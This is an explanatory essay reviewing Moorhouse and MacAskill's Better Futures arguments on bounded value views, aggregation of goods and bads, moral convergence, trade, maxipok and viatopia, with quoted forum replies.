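When bads outweigh goods, the joint value is $-v(b-g)$. Suppose humanity fills all $10^{22}$ star systems and exactly one of them is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The goods are worth almost 1 and the bad system is worth $-1/2$, so separate aggregation gives just under 0.5. Joint aggregation gives almost exactly 1.

| Bad systems out of $10^{22}$ | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
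|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | just under 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1% of them | almost 0 | 1.00 |
| 49% of them | almost 0 | 1.00 |
| Exactly half | 0 | 0 |

On separate aggregation, a future falls below the line if even one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources goes to bad things. That share of the world's current wealth of $400 trillion is about four millionths of a cent. (The essay's figure, under a ten-millionth of a cent, would be right in dollars.) Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate views are fussy because only a civilisation almost completely free of bads would qualify. If bads count for more than equivalent goods, as many people believe, the tolerance is smaller still.

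This conclusion depends on how far the civilisation spreads. Suppose that one part in 10,000 of what a civilisation produces is bad. If it stops at 100 star systems, the bads amount to a hundredth of a system and the future scores about 0.98. If it fills all $10^{22}$ systems with the same mixture, the future scores almost zero. So separate aggregation is easygoing about small, pleasant civilisations and fussy about vast ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect widespread settlement, which makes vast civilisations the more relevant case. But a society that stayed near home could reach a mostly-great future without being perfect.

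The results of separate aggregation also depend on the unit of counting. OscarD, a commenter on MacAskill and finm's summary of the essay, found the view implausible partly because it is unclear whether to sort goods from bads by moments, whole lives or galaxies. Every toothache counts as a bad if the unit is a moment, but a happy life with some toothache counts wholly as a good if the unit is a life, which lets far more futures qualify as near-best.

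A higher limit would make a separate view more tolerant of bads. With $v(x) = x/(10^{20}+x)$, a future can contain nearly 1% bads before it loses half its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views are nearly linear and that common-sense utopia would be almost worthless on them. The second objection is right, but the first is overstated, because a future that put a tenth of all resources to the best use and a thousandth to bad use would score about 0.83 on this function, compared with about 0.1 on a linear view. Whether such a future is likely without deliberate effort again depends on how rare the best uses are.

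Views on which value grows slowly but without limit also deserve more attention than they get in the essay. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, $\ln(1+x)$, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about 53% of the possible value. But if the same function applies separately to bads, bads that take up one part in $10^{11}$ of resources are enough to remove half the value.

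### The case against joint aggregation

Joint aggregation with a low limit is the only easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find, and they think it has serious defects. They call one of these defects *scale-tipping*. On this view, a universe with exactly as many bad systems as good ones has a value of zero. If five of its $10^{22}$ systems change from bad to good, the surplus of ten good systems raises the value to 0.91, which counts as a eutopia. It is hard to believe that so small a change could make a universe half full of misery nearly as good as possible.

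Another defect concerns all difference-making views. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. It seems obvious that anyone who wants the world to be good should prefer the dominant option. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) use a coin toss to show how an aversion to risk in the difference one makes breaks this rule. If the agent does nothing, the world's value will be 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, for a total of 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, for a total of 10 or slightly more than 20. B dominates A, because each offers an even chance of 10 and B's other outcome is better. But an agent who is sufficiently averse to this kind of risk will prefer A, because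 A is certain to add 10 and B might add nothing.

A bounded difference-making view instead ranks A above B. If we apply $x/(1+x)$ to the differences, A is worth 10/11, or about 0.91. B is worth the average of zero and a number below 1, which is less than 0.5 even if B's better outcome is a billion.

Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences cannot come purely from a desire for the world to be better, and leave open whether something else could justify them. The forum post *Better difference-making views* suggests sorting the outcomes of acting and of doing nothing from worst to best, then comparing the worst with the worst and the best with the best. In the coin example, A then adds 10 and 10, while B adds 10 and slightly more than 10, so B ranks higher. The post also suggests not always treating inaction as the baseline, but most ways of doing this let the ranking of two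 options depend on whether a third is available.

The remaining objection is about very bad futures. If value has a lower limit, then adding a vast amount of suffering to an already terrible world hardly makes it worse. On a joint view, it would be worth accepting a 50% chance of that extra suffering for a 50% chance of enough goods to cancel the suffering that already exists. If value has no lower limit, the worst future could be as bad as $-10^{22}$ on a scale where the best is 1. Any chance of it above one in $10^{22}$ would then outweigh near-certainty of the best future, so extinction would be better than taking that chance. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow an exception if aliens would otherwise settle our part of space and be more likely than humans to make it terrible.

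These objections are less specific to the easygoing view than the essay suggests. Separate views with a low limit are also difference-making, so they conflict with stochastic dominance in the same way. They also face the same choice between indifference to extra suffering and a preference for extinction, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill call separate views without a lower limit "perhaps the least implausible bounded views". Separate aggregation avoids only one of the three problems, scale-tipping, and joint aggregation may be able to avoid it too.

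OscarD proposed such a view in his comments. On this view, a world's value is the average welfare of its inhabitants multiplied by a function of their number that levels off, though value stays linear for worlds that are bad overall. A full universe has a value of 0.98 if 1% of its systems are bad, and 0.5 if a quarter are. When good and bad systems are nearly balanced, turning five from bad to good barely changes the value, because the average hardly moves.

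MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the simplest version of this idea, known as a *variable-value* view, and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. But he saw three problems. The view must be about the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice. It would probably make near-term extinction look very good. And it violates *separability*, the principle that which option is better should not depend on people the choice cannot affect. Without separability, what we ought to do now could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. OscarD accepted these points and said he favoured the total view anyway.

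The fat-tail argument raises a further difficulty, because OscarD's formula puts no limit on average welfare. If some possible minds could be a thousand times better off than the happiest humans, a world of happy humans would score at most a thousandth of the best possible score. A future can still score well on this view with a smaller population or a moderate share of bads, but the view is easygoing overall only if a single being's welfare also has a limit not far above that of a very good human life.

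### Fanaticism against the alternatives

The argument now depends on which implausible implications are worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject easygoing views because of what they imply about finely balanced universes and very bad futures. But linear views implausibly imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people's judgements about a happy society of a hundred billion people are surely firmer than their judgements about a universe divided evenly between bliss and misery. If intuitions about the divided universe count as evidence against easygoing views, intuitions about the happy society should also count against linear views.

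In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on joint work with Tarsney, MacAskill lists an extreme form of fanaticism among four implications of total utilitarianism that he finds very unintuitive. The draft proposes a bounded alternative on which similar experiences add less and less value as their number grows, so the best future contains a great variety of good experiences. This view aggregates goods and bads separately. MacAskill admits that on any view with a lower limit on value, adding suffering to an already terrible world can make it barely worse. He thinks one must accept this, accept fanaticism, or stop maximising expected value.

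The new view avoids fanaticism but is still fussy. In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill points out that a future of joyful and highly diverse lives could still miss most of the possible value if all of them were recognisably human and none were alien or artificial. This gives *No Easy Eutopia* some support, since a view designed to fix the faults of linear views also makes eutopia a narrow target, though for a different reason.

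Still, the sorting shows that easygoing views are hard to construct and have odd implications in extreme cases, not that they are probably false. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the surviving view a "narrow slice" of the possibilities, but the number of formulas on each side is weak evidence of which side is right. A reader who is very confident that common-sense utopia is a great achievement has a reason to accept those implications to keep that judgement.

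Such a reader could also drop the assumption that any two prospects are comparable. Suppose common-sense utopia is clearly better than a 5% chance of a best feasible future (with extinction otherwise) and clearly worse than a 95% chance, but there is no fact about how it compares with the gambles in between. Its value is then a range from 0.05 to 0.95, and it neither reaches the mostly-great line nor falls short of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some incomplete views still allow numerical measurement, but they don't examine a case like this. It would still be true that few futures definitely count as mostly great, but it would no longer follow that the rest lose most of the achievable value. If a typical surviving future had this range and the chance of survival were 80%, the shortfall in Flourishing could be anything from about a fifth as large a problem as the risk of not Surviving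 to 76 times as large.

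## Whether society will aim at the target, and how far to gamble on it

Moorhouse and MacAskill open Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) with two examples to show that a narrow target can still be easy to hit, because people may aim at it or some other force may push them towards it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce working wings, yet flight evolved in animals more than once.

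These possibilities changed MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what it could be, assuming humanity survives. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10% after more analysis. Most of the value he expects from survival therefore seems to come from the chance that people will deliberately steer toward a near-best future.

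### Whether people would converge on the right view

The most hopeful possibility is that most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this *WAM-convergence*, for widespread, accurate and motivational. It requires people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who would keep helping the poor after learning that another cause mattered more doesn't have that motive. If such convergence were reliable, even a world dictator would probably bring about a mostly-great future, and a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this.

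People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may end once a rich society starts to pursue what it values for its own sake. Some of the agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. People also haven't reflected for very long, and their views may move further apart as they continue. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection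 would leave people ten times as far apart. But a random walk doesn't tend towards the truth, so the model assumes the pessimistic answer. If better arguments tend to win, longer reflection could bring people together.

Past moral progress is also weak evidence that society will aim at the target. People today judge history by values that history produced, so it would look like progress whichever way it had gone. A total utilitarian could even regard smaller families as an enormous loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. Much real progress happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will never exist or digital servants designed to enjoy servitude.

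Very advanced AI could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people might not want to follow its advice. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers instead, and still buy the present. Greater wealth could do more to make people altruistic. Suppose a person's utility is $f(x) + y$, where $x$ is spending on themselves, $y$ is spending on others, and each extra unit of $x$ adds less than the one before. Once $x$ is large enough, all further money goes to $y$. As evidence against this, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion their wealth could earn. They concede that giving is perhaps 20–50% of what billionaires actually spend, which makes the evidence much weaker. Their better objection is that $y$ could instead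 be spending on anything people never tire of, such as owning more galaxies or building shrines to themselves.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral facts, the correct view is probably strange to us. People might learn it and not care, or, if moral beliefs motivate by themselves, avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, the "correct" view is whatever a person would value after ideal reflection, and people with different starting points have little reason to converge. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The comparison depends on their conjecture that a few uses of resources are far better than the rest.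 If thousands of different experiences were nearly as good as the best, two utilitarians could disagree about the best one and still approve of each other's futures.

### Trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in a minority with the right view, perhaps as few as one person in a million, who bargain with everyone else. A rich collector can acquire most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because other people care less about the coins. Moral trade could work similarly. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other 20 billion or so galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. Groups can also use the same resources to satisfy both their values, for example by creating beings who are both blissful and wise.

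Trade is least useful when several groups hold linear views, because all of them want as many galaxies as possible. Unless one arrangement of matter satisfies more than one group, each gets only what it can make from its own share. The case for a narrow target is also strongest under linear views. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population, so if one person in a hundred is altruistic, altruists will make up about 10% of that group. For altruists to control half of the resources that people with linear preferences hold, about one person in twenty would have to be altruistic, and they would all have to agree on the correct view.

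Threats could undo the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. If people spend 1% of all resources carrying out such threats, and goods and bads count equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, one because those resources do no good and another because they do harm. If bads count a hundred times as much, the harm is 1 and the good is 0.99, so the future's total value is below zero. On a bounded view with separate aggregation, even a small share of executed threats probably rules out a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if society could prevent such threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on linear views. But they admit they haven't studied threats closely, and they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably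 stopped them.

Trade also fails if the few people in power all hold the wrong view, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. If nobody aims at the good, self-interest is unlikely to be enough. It made humanity rich because both sides of a bargain gain, but it gives people little reason to create additional happy lives.

### The case against seeking power

If other people will probably never share one's values, it may seem that the best plan is to gain as much power as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply by distinguishing three scenarios, all under good conditions:

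- *Almost no convergence*: beings with different preferences hardly ever reach the same moral view.
- *Convergence among humans*: humans generally agree after reflection, but aliens and AIs don't agree with them.
- *Broad convergence*: a fairly large fraction of humans, aliens and AIs come to agree and act on the shared view.

Many people believe in convergence among humans, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is less likely than the other two. Shared human preferences are too vague to pick out a target this narrow, and anything strong enough to do so, such as much better arguments for the correct view, would probably influence aliens and AIs too.

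Seeking power makes most sense if there is almost no convergence. Suppose someone has a billionth of all power, in a world on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. Increasing their power a hundredfold would gain about one part in a million. Under broad convergence, with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, they could do as much good by raising the chance of Surviving by one part in 100,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a life's work can achieve more than that. Their assumption is optimistic but not absurd, since it means ten thousand such people could raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points.

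The comparison also assumes that broad convergence is reasonably likely and that the two worlds have similar amounts at stake. MacAskill says he would probably care less about cosmic scale if there were no convergence, though he and Moorhouse call this point much more debatable. They also concede that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. Someone with 1% of all power who could double it would gain ten thousand times as much as the person in the example, so the argument gives the least reason for restraint to the people whose ambitions matter most.

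### Choosing between moral views

Even someone who knew the odds of each future would have to decide how much to risk for the best one, and the answer depends on which moral view is correct. *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example with three utilitarian views, each with a one-in-three chance of being right.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
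| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

A *safety-focused* option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An *upside-focused* option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. In the calculation, eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia is the worst.

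The obvious method is to average the three rows as they stand. The safety-focused option then scores about 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333, which is far worse than extinction. Nearly all of the difference comes from the −10,000. Without the view that is bounded above only, the upside-focused option would score higher, at 0.60 to 0.41, but a credence of one in 5,000 in that view is enough to reverse the result.

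Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. The method assigns the best feasible future a value of 1 on every view. On the unbounded view, a larger universe makes the best feasible future more valuable, so anything of fixed value, such as saving a city, becomes a smaller fraction of it. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that someone who learned this would have to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about cities, as the method requires.

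Another method is to compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so they should agree that the worst future is worth −10,000. On the unbounded view, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, so it is now worth 10,000. The two bounded views agree about good futures, so on both the best future is still worth 1. Summed over the three views, the safety-focused option scores about 500 and the upside-focused option about 5,000. If the two bounded views remain equally likely, the upside-focused option scores higher whenever the unbounded view has more than about an 8% chance of being right. Someone who thinks the unbounded view is probably false could therefore still favour the upside-focused option, despite its 20% chance of extinction and 10% chance of dystopia.

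A third method, *variance normalisation*, gives each view the same spread of value across a fixed probability distribution of outcomes. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, the safety-focused option scores slightly higher than the upside-focused one. But the ranking depends on the distribution. If the four outcomes in the table are equally likely, the upside-focused option leads by 1.38 to 1.05.

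Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that, on the methods they find most plausible, unbounded views should have more influence than bounded ones, at least when every option is better than extinction. They also mention a reason to think the opposite, which is that an unbounded view's influence might do more good, by that view's own standards, in some possible world where far more value is achievable than in ours. The view would then have little influence here. The difficulty of comparing views is also why MacAskill only partly accepted Carl Shulman's case for concentrating on worlds where value is easy to achieve. In his view, there may be less at stake if an undemanding moral theory is correct than if a demanding one is.

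### Aiming at a target one will probably miss

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, the reader who compared society to a drifting ship accepted that the best futures are a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect convergence to fail and trade to face serious obstacles, so the reader, citing *The Tyranny of the Ideal* by the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, asked why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss instead of working towards a very good society that is easier to reach and likely to last.

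Moorhouse replied that aiming to make great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for finding the actions with the highest expected value. He agreed that the plan with the best chance of a great future could be a bad one, for example if it gave all power to one group in the hope that the group would choose well. Even if a desperate gamble had the highest expected value, it might still be wrong to take it. He hoped that in practice pursuing either aim would lead to similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

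The reader answered that the two aims can conflict, citing Gaus's cases where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Suppose society could settle permanently for a future worth 0.05, or stay open to change and end up with either a best feasible future or one worth 0.01. Staying open has the higher expected value only if the chance of the best future is above about 4%, so we still need to estimate that chance even if we use Moorhouse's heuristic.

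Moorhouse compared his heuristic to *maxipok*, a rule from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It tells people who want to do impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the benefit of an action into two parts:

$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

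Here $P$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and $K$ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript $x$ stands for the action and $b$ for doing nothing. Under maxipok, only the first part matters. Suppose a world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from terrorism but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. With $K_b$ set at 1, the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

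The rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, and if nothing people did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy* and reject it. If some groups use their share of space superbly and others waste theirs, the future's value could fall anywhere between the extremes. One argument for Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than almost all others, but in the forum summary, *Against Maxipok*, they say they wouldn't bet on this. *No Easy Eutopia* relies on a milder claim, that most uses are less than half as good as the best. The two positions are compatible, but the larger the gap between the best uses and the rest, the closer a future without any deliberate aim comes to being worthless, as Dichotomy would have it.

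A commenter objected that maxipok is only a rule of thumb, as Bostrom wrote, so a few counterexamples don't refute it, and the test is whether another rule would do better in practice. The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value. Those arrangements would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

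Moorhouse's heuristic can go wrong in the opposite way, by ignoring improvements to futures that fall short of great. Suppose a policy raises the chance of a best feasible future from 10% to 11% but halves the value of all other surviving futures, from 0.3 to 0.15. Expected value then falls from 0.37 to 0.24. The series avoids this mistake when it uses Flourishing as its measure, because Flourishing counts every gain.

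### Viatopia and the very long run

MacAskill's practical answer is to aim for *viatopia*, a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they are. In *Better Futures*, he suggests that viatopia would have very low existential risk, allow many moral views to flourish, keep many futures possible, and have people make major decisions through careful reflection. One proposal for it is a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before making irreversible choices. MacAskill thinks that getting closer to viatopia is the key priority today, and that committing to any particular ideal society would be a great mistake.

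MacAskill returned to the idea in *Viatopia*, an essay dated 7 January 2026 on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page. Two weeks later, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi listed steps that would help keep options open. Governments could temporarily ban space settlement and require regular renewal of major treaties on digital rights. They could also ensure that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern advanced AI.

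Viatopia partly addresses the reader's worry, because low risk and thoughtful institutions are valuable even if society never reaches a near-best future. But it leads to a near-best future only if reflection brings enough people to the right view, or if those who reach that view can trade with the rest. Preserving many moral views also means that people who disagree might make threats against each other's values. A viatopia would therefore need some way to prevent such threats, a problem Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open.

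In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, James Brobin doubted that anyone can plan so far ahead. He argued that people's ideas about the world after advanced AI vary so widely that it would be better to prepare for many possibilities. He was also sceptical that the effects of present actions could last for millions of years, and pointed out that later governments or companies could easily override a treaty on space. Moorhouse agreed that such treaties probably wouldn't hold. He wasn't confident that effects could last that long either, but thought it plausible enough to influence priorities. He added that most of Forethought's topics could matter enormously within our own lifetimes, so its choice of projects rarely depends on the distant future.

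That is a good reason to study those topics, but the comparison between Flourishing and Surviving depends on gains that last. An institution with a 0.1% chance of being overturned each century has about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce institutions permanently, and that whoever settles a star system first may be able to defend it indefinitely. They think values, institutions or power are at least as likely to become locked in this century as humanity is to go extinct. A commenter doubted that even an AI with fixed values would stay the same, since new evidence could change how it understands the concepts used to express those values. Extinction doesn't depend on any institution lasting, so the benefit of preventing it is easier to predict than the benefit of improving a treaty or a constitution.
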